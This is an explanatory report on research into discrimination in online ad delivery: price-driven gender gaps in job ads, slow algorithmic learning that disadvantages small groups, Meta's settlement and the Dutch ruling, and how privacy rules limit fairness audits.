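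The campaign group Global Witness found the stereotyped pattern in Facebook job ads in six countries. Ads for mechanics went mostly to men and ads for preschool teachers mostly to women, according to KVIA, an American television station. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent this (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). A generally higher price for showing ads to women cannot explain this pattern either, since some job ads went mostly to men and others mostly to women.

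Before that decision, Meta had built a system for housing ads under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice and voluntarily extended it to job ads. The system adjusts bids while an ad is running to bring its audience closer to the mix of people who could have seen it. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested it with a hair-product ad that normally reached an audience that was 60–65% Black. Labelling the ad as housing lowered that figure to 43–44%, close to their estimate of the Black share of people who could have seen it. Labelling it as employment lowered the figure only to 55–60%. This result comes from one ad and concerns race, not gender, but it suggests that the correction is much weaker for job ads. Across all their tests of the housing setting, the cost of reaching each person rose by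 an average of 12%.

*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) provides newer evidence on price. The researchers worked with a US state agency that advertised help for small businesses on Google Search. In one campaign, the agency asked Google to maximise clicks, and 55% of the displays to people whose gender Google had inferred went to men. When the researchers targeted men and women separately with equal budgets, displays to women cost more, and men still saw more ads. This fits crowding out, on a different platform and with a different kind of ad. But in another campaign with the same ads, the agency asked for useful actions on its website instead of clicks, and slightly more of the displays went to women. The advertiser's chosen goal evidently matters as well as the price.

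### How others use the finding

The STEM study is now a standard reference for uneven ad delivery. Lambrecht's CV lists White House reports that cite it, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, cites it alongside Datta and colleagues and the 2021 job-ad audit as evidence that neutral systems can reproduce inequality. *Applied and Filtered* mentions that fewer women saw the ad but omits the price explanation, which was the STEM study's main contribution.

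Corpus and Koenecke include the explanation but treat it as demonstrated. The abstract of the STEM study lends itself to this reading because it states without qualification that the gap "happened because younger women are a prized demographic". The main text describes the evidence only as suggestive.

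## How slow learning can disadvantage small groups, and what regulators can do

Lambrecht and Tucker's second explanation for uneven ad delivery is that a platform takes longer to judge an ad that few people see. They started from a finding by Latanya Sweeney of Harvard University. A search for her own name had brought up the ad "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" from a company that sells public records, though the company had no arrest record for her. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), Sweeney then searched for 2,184 names on two websites that carried Google ads. Names given mostly to Black babies, such as DeShawn and Jermaine, brought up ads suggesting an arrest in 81–86% of searches on one site and 92–95% on the other. For names given mostly to white babies, such as Jill and Emma, the ranges were 23–29% and 0–60%.

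The company said it gave Google the same ad text for groups of surnames, whatever the first name. If so, the difference came from Google's system or from the people searching, who may have clicked more often on arrest ads beside Black names. Sweeney could see only what a searcher sees and did not determine the cause.

### The cold-start problem

A new ad has no history of clicks, so a platform has to show it to some people before it can tell whether the ad is any good. This is the cold-start problem. Lambrecht and Tucker illustrate it with a group of 300 Black people and a group of 3,000 white people. Suppose the platform needs 100 views from each group to find out that an ad is bad:

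share of the group that sees the ad = views needed ÷ size of the group

The share is 33% in the small group and 3% in the large one. If nobody sees the ad twice, it reaches 100 people in each group, but a member of the small group is ten times as likely to see it.

This calculation does not depend on race. Another of their examples is a lender that advertises expensive loans county by county. Blaine County, Nebraska, has 470 residents, so 100 ad views would cover 21% of them, but only a tiny fraction of Los Angeles County's residents.

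### A test with 865 names

In 2019 Lambrecht and Tucker bought Google search ads themselves, which gave them data that Sweeney did not have. They combined 62 first names from Sweeney's list with 14 common American surnames and dropped three combinations that belong to well-known people, such as the blues singer Tyrone Davis. They ran a separate six-week campaign for each of the other 865 names, with the same ad about federal government jobs and the same maximum bid of $10 per click.

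| | Black names | White names |
|---|---|---|
| Average displays per campaign | 13 | 88 |
| Average click rate | 0.53% | 0.56% |
| Campaigns with a quality score | 74% | 95% |
| Campaigns still eligible to run at the end | 22% | 11% |

Every quality score Google gave the ad was low, and a low score often stopped the ad from running. People search for the white names more often, so Google had rejected the ad for more of them by the end.

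The similar click rates, which are averages across campaigns, are evidence against the idea that searchers' own prejudice kept the ad running. But pooling all the displays gives a click rate of 1.1% for Black names and 0.7% for white names, so clicks may have played some part. Lambrecht and Tucker prefer the average across campaigns because Google optimises each campaign separately.

If slow learning explains the gap in eligibility, the gap should be smaller between names that people search for equally often. The next table shows the gap remaining after various adjustments, in percentage points, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors. The adjusted figures also account for the number of displays.

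| Adjusted for | Remaining gap | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.1 | 6.2 to 16.0 |
| Monthly searches | 4.6 | −0.9 to 10.1 |
| Price of a first-page position | 6.5 | 2.3 to 10.7 |
| Both | 2.8 | −1.9 to 7.4 |

Search volume accounts for more than half of the gap. The remaining gap is not statistically significant, but its margin of error still includes a gap almost as large as the original. Lambrecht and Tucker conclude that price "plays only a small part", but adjusting for it removes about 40% of the gap.

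The missing quality scores are weaker evidence of slow learning than they seem. Campaigns without a score averaged 0.1 displays, so nearly all had never appeared. Excluding the campaigns that never appeared narrows the gap in eligibility to 7.5 points.

### What the test does and does not explain

The main result is that, at the end of the six weeks, the ad was about twice as likely to still be eligible to appear in a search for a Black name as in one for a white name. Until then, it had appeared far more often beside white names, and the number of searches does not fully explain the difference. Google's estimates average about 13,000 searches a month for the white names and 4,600 for the Black names. Over the six weeks, the ad therefore appeared roughly 4.8 times per thousand searches for white names and 2.0 times per thousand for Black names.

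This comparison is crude, because Google gives search volumes only in wide bands and a few very popular names dominate the averages. Still, it does not support the abstract's claim that a larger proportion of Black-name searches are likely to show a low-quality ad. That would be true over the life of the campaigns only if the imbalance at the end lasted long enough to outweigh the earlier one.

Slow learning also does not fully explain Sweeney's results. It can keep a bad ad running, but Sweeney found that one wording appeared much more often than another from the same company. If Google had not yet learned which wording people preferred, searches for Black names should have shown something close to the starting mix of ads. To produce arrest ads in more than 90% of searches, that mix would have had to be almost entirely arrest ads.

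Lambrecht and Tucker accept that advertisers' deliberate policies may have contributed. In their data, each public-records company that advertised received on average 18.3% of the available displays on searches for Black names and 10.3% on searches for white names.

### When the ad is useful

Slow learning can also help a small group if people would benefit from seeing the ad. In a second test, Lambrecht and Tucker advertised a government page about employment law to people who searched for "discrimination" together with one of 12 religious terms. Within a day, Google had given the ad a low quality score for "Jewish" after 18 displays and for "Muslim" after 20, and it could no longer appear in those searches. It stayed eligible for most of the terms that few people searched for, including "Buddhist" and "Protestant". The groups that searched most for help therefore lost the ad first, regardless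 of their size in the population, since the United States has more Protestants than Muslims.

The numbers are too small to establish much about differences between groups. The ad also stayed eligible for "Christian", after 25 displays and two clicks, while "Jewish" had one click and "Muslim" none. One more click might have changed the outcome. But the test shows that Google can reject an ad after only about 20 displays.

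### Why proportions matter, and how pooling might help

One objection to the cold-start argument is that the same number of people see the bad ad in each group. Drawing on work by the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, Lambrecht and Tucker reply that fairness depends on each member's chance of being affected. Someone concerned only with total harm could reasonably disagree.

Their argument is stronger for name searches, because the person harmed is usually not the one who sees the ad. A job applicant is affected by whether an arrest ad appears when an employer looks up the applicant's name, regardless of how many times the ad is displayed in total.

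Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that platforms pool data across groups that receive the same or very similar ads. In their example, a single pool of 3,300 people would need only 100 views in total, so each person's chance of seeing the bad ad would be about 3%. Around nine people in the small group would see it instead of 100.

Pooling works well only if the groups respond alike. Otherwise, an ad that appeals to a small minority could disappear because the majority ignores it, which would disadvantage the minority in a different way. Lambrecht and Tucker recommend looking first for the kinds of advertising where slow learning could do the most harm, but they do not propose a specific design.

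### Publishing the code

When Lambrecht and Tucker wrote the job-ad paper, a popular proposal was to make companies publish the code of their algorithms. Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, had asked internet companies to do so. Lambrecht and Tucker argue that publishing the code would not have helped regulators foresee the gap between men and women. An inspector would probably have found a program that keeps advertisers' costs down. To predict the gap, the inspector would also have needed to know how much other advertisers pay to reach women.

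In the later search study, they add that proposals for transparency and auditing tend to assume a system trained once on fixed data. An audit based on that assumption could miss an imbalance that appears only while the system is collecting new data.

This is a good argument against relying on code, but a weaker one against transparency in general. Lambrecht and Tucker found both imbalances in the results that platforms report to advertisers. A regulator could require platforms to publish similar results for job and housing ads throughout each campaign. Ali and colleagues found evidence that Facebook's image analysis affects who sees an ad, so an inspector with access to the company's models might also have found more than cost minimisation.

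### When the law blocks a remedy

American employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, such as sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intends to discriminate. A minimum height for a job, for example, applies to everyone but excludes more women than men.

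A job ad that is open to everyone but reaches mostly men raises a question of disparate impact. The obvious correction is to run separate campaigns for men and women, but each campaign looks like disparate treatment. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried this with the STEM ad, Facebook did not approve it, saying that federal law forbids aiming a job ad at only one gender.

It is also hard to say how large a disparate impact the original ad had. Sweeney describes a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission test under which an employer may be responsible for discrimination if the ratio of the effects on two groups is below 80%. The test is for employment practices, not ads, but whether the STEM ad falls below 80% depends on the comparison. Women received 78% as many displays of the ad as men did. Relative to the number of Facebook users of each sex, the ratio is about 54% using Lambrecht and Tucker's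 worldwide figure for active users and almost 100% using their figure for profiles.

Facebook had a reasonable case for refusing the ad. A platform cannot easily tell advertisers who will run matching campaigns for both sexes from those who want to hire only men, and an exception would make it easier for the latter to exclude women. Lambrecht and Tucker acknowledge that the law on targeted job ads is unsettled, including whether it covers targeting meant to reach more members of a protected group. Facebook's own policy blocked the ad, and a court might have taken a different view.

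To avoid the conflict, they propose that platforms offer balanced delivery. An advertiser would ask for a campaign to reach specified groups equally, and the platform would balance it. The main weakness is that balancing would be voluntary. It usually requires buying more expensive displays, so advertisers who care about fairness would pay extra while others carried on as before.

### Meta's settlement and the Dutch decision

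In the United States, a legal settlement made a version of this idea compulsory for housing ads. The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 and announced the settlement the same day. It alleged that Meta's housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics, partly through the algorithms that decide who receives them. Meta denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay $115,054, the highest penalty the law allowed, according to Reuters (2022). It also agreed to stop offering housing advertisers a tool for targeting people who resembled an existing audience, and to build the Variance Reduction System to correct the delivery of housing ads.

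IoT World Today's *Meta Unveils New Ad Algorithms to Settle DOJ Lawsuit* reports that the system aims to match the mix of eligible people by sex and estimated race or ethnicity. This differs from the equal split that Lambrecht and Tucker proposed. If 60% of eligible people are women, the target is close to 60%, not 50%. Because the system corrects the audience itself, it can act on an imbalance caused by rival bids or by Meta's predictions. But it would not have solved the problem in the search study, where every name had a separate campaign and the imbalance was between campaigns.

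The Justice Department says Meta and the government later agreed on numerical targets, with court oversight to run until 27 June 2026. The legal obligation applied only to housing ads.

According to KVIA, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in February 2025 that Meta had failed to show that its job ad algorithm does not discriminate by gender, and said that the company must revise it. In the translation quoted by HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*, Meta "made prohibited discrimination on the grounds of gender". The institute's decisions are not legally binding.

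The Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann was among the groups that brought complaints in the Netherlands and France based on Global Witness's tests. Its lawyer, Berty Bannor, said in an October 2026 interview with the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, that the tests used real vacancies from the job site Indeed with gender-neutral pictures and wording. Bannor also said that the institute's decision had confirmed the discrimination.

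Lambrecht and Tucker urged regulators to understand the economic forces behind an uneven outcome before blaming a platform or an advertiser. This is sensible advice for choosing a remedy, since correcting for high prices may not fix a faulty prediction, but it is less persuasive as a reason to delay assigning responsibility. Only Meta can see the bids, predictions and results together, so few cases could succeed if complainants had to prove the cause first.

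### Privacy rules and missing data

Correcting delivery by sex or race requires data on sex or race, which privacy rules often discourage companies from collecting. Lambrecht spoke about this in a talk titled "Decreased regulatory and firm oversight of unintended discrimination against protected classes" at a 2023 conference held by the Marketing Science Institute and the Brookings Institution.

Lambrecht, Tucker and eight co-authors make the same argument in *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Privacy Regulation for Consumer Marketing* (Dubé, Lynch et al., 2025). Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, a company should collect data on a person's sex only when a task requires it. Without such data, a company cannot easily check whether its marketing treats groups unequally, or correct an algorithm that relies on other information closely linked to sex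 or race.

In a longer version from 2024, Dubé, Bergemann and colleagues apply this to Lambrecht's research. She and Tucker could detect the gap in the STEM ad only because Facebook records gender, even though the campaign did not use it for targeting. A freelance work platform also asked freelancers for their gender, and without that, Lambrecht, Mimansa Bairathi and Xu Zhang could not have found that women there received lower ratings than men. Like Corpus and Koenecke, the 2024 version treats higher prices as the proven cause of the STEM gap.

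The 2025 article also argues more broadly about who gains from privacy rules. Richer, older and better-educated people tend to value privacy more. Companies often have incomplete records on poorer people and may leave them out of useful offers. The rules can also hurt small businesses. If Meta could not use data from outside its own platforms, the median small advertiser would lose 4.6 times as many customers per $1,000 of advertising as the median large one.

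These drawbacks are real, but the article cannot show that they outweigh the benefits. Dubé and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have measured what consumers gain economically from privacy rules, and in the 2024 version they set aside the legal case for privacy as a fundamental right. They also recognise that missing data can protect disadvantaged people from surveillance by companies and governments.

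A regulator can allow limited collection of data on protected characteristics. According to the 2024 version, American mortgage lenders must record borrowers' protected characteristics, while other consumer lenders are largely barred from doing so. A similar requirement for job ads could let companies use gender data to check who saw an ad, but not to target it.

Lambrecht's public remarks on privacy have been more cautious. At a hearing in the FTC's *Competition and Consumer Protection in the 21st Century* (2018) series, she said the question was "how to get the balance right". She said that targeted ads help pay for free content and that less targeting could reduce what websites earn, but also that consumers often cannot see or control how companies track them. European rules offer more control, but she warned that using it can be "very, very effortful".

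Allie Bohm of the campaign group Public Knowledge, who sat on the same panel, argued that limiting data could bring back ads matched to the content of a page, such as ads for sports fans on ESPN. These ads need little information about the reader, and more companies could compete to sell them. Bohm also warned that data-driven targeting can hide jobs and housing from people whom an algorithm considers uninterested. Matching ads to pages would not remove that risk, because a job ad on a sports site may still reach mostly men, and a site that doesn't record its readers' gender would have trouble detecting the imbalance.
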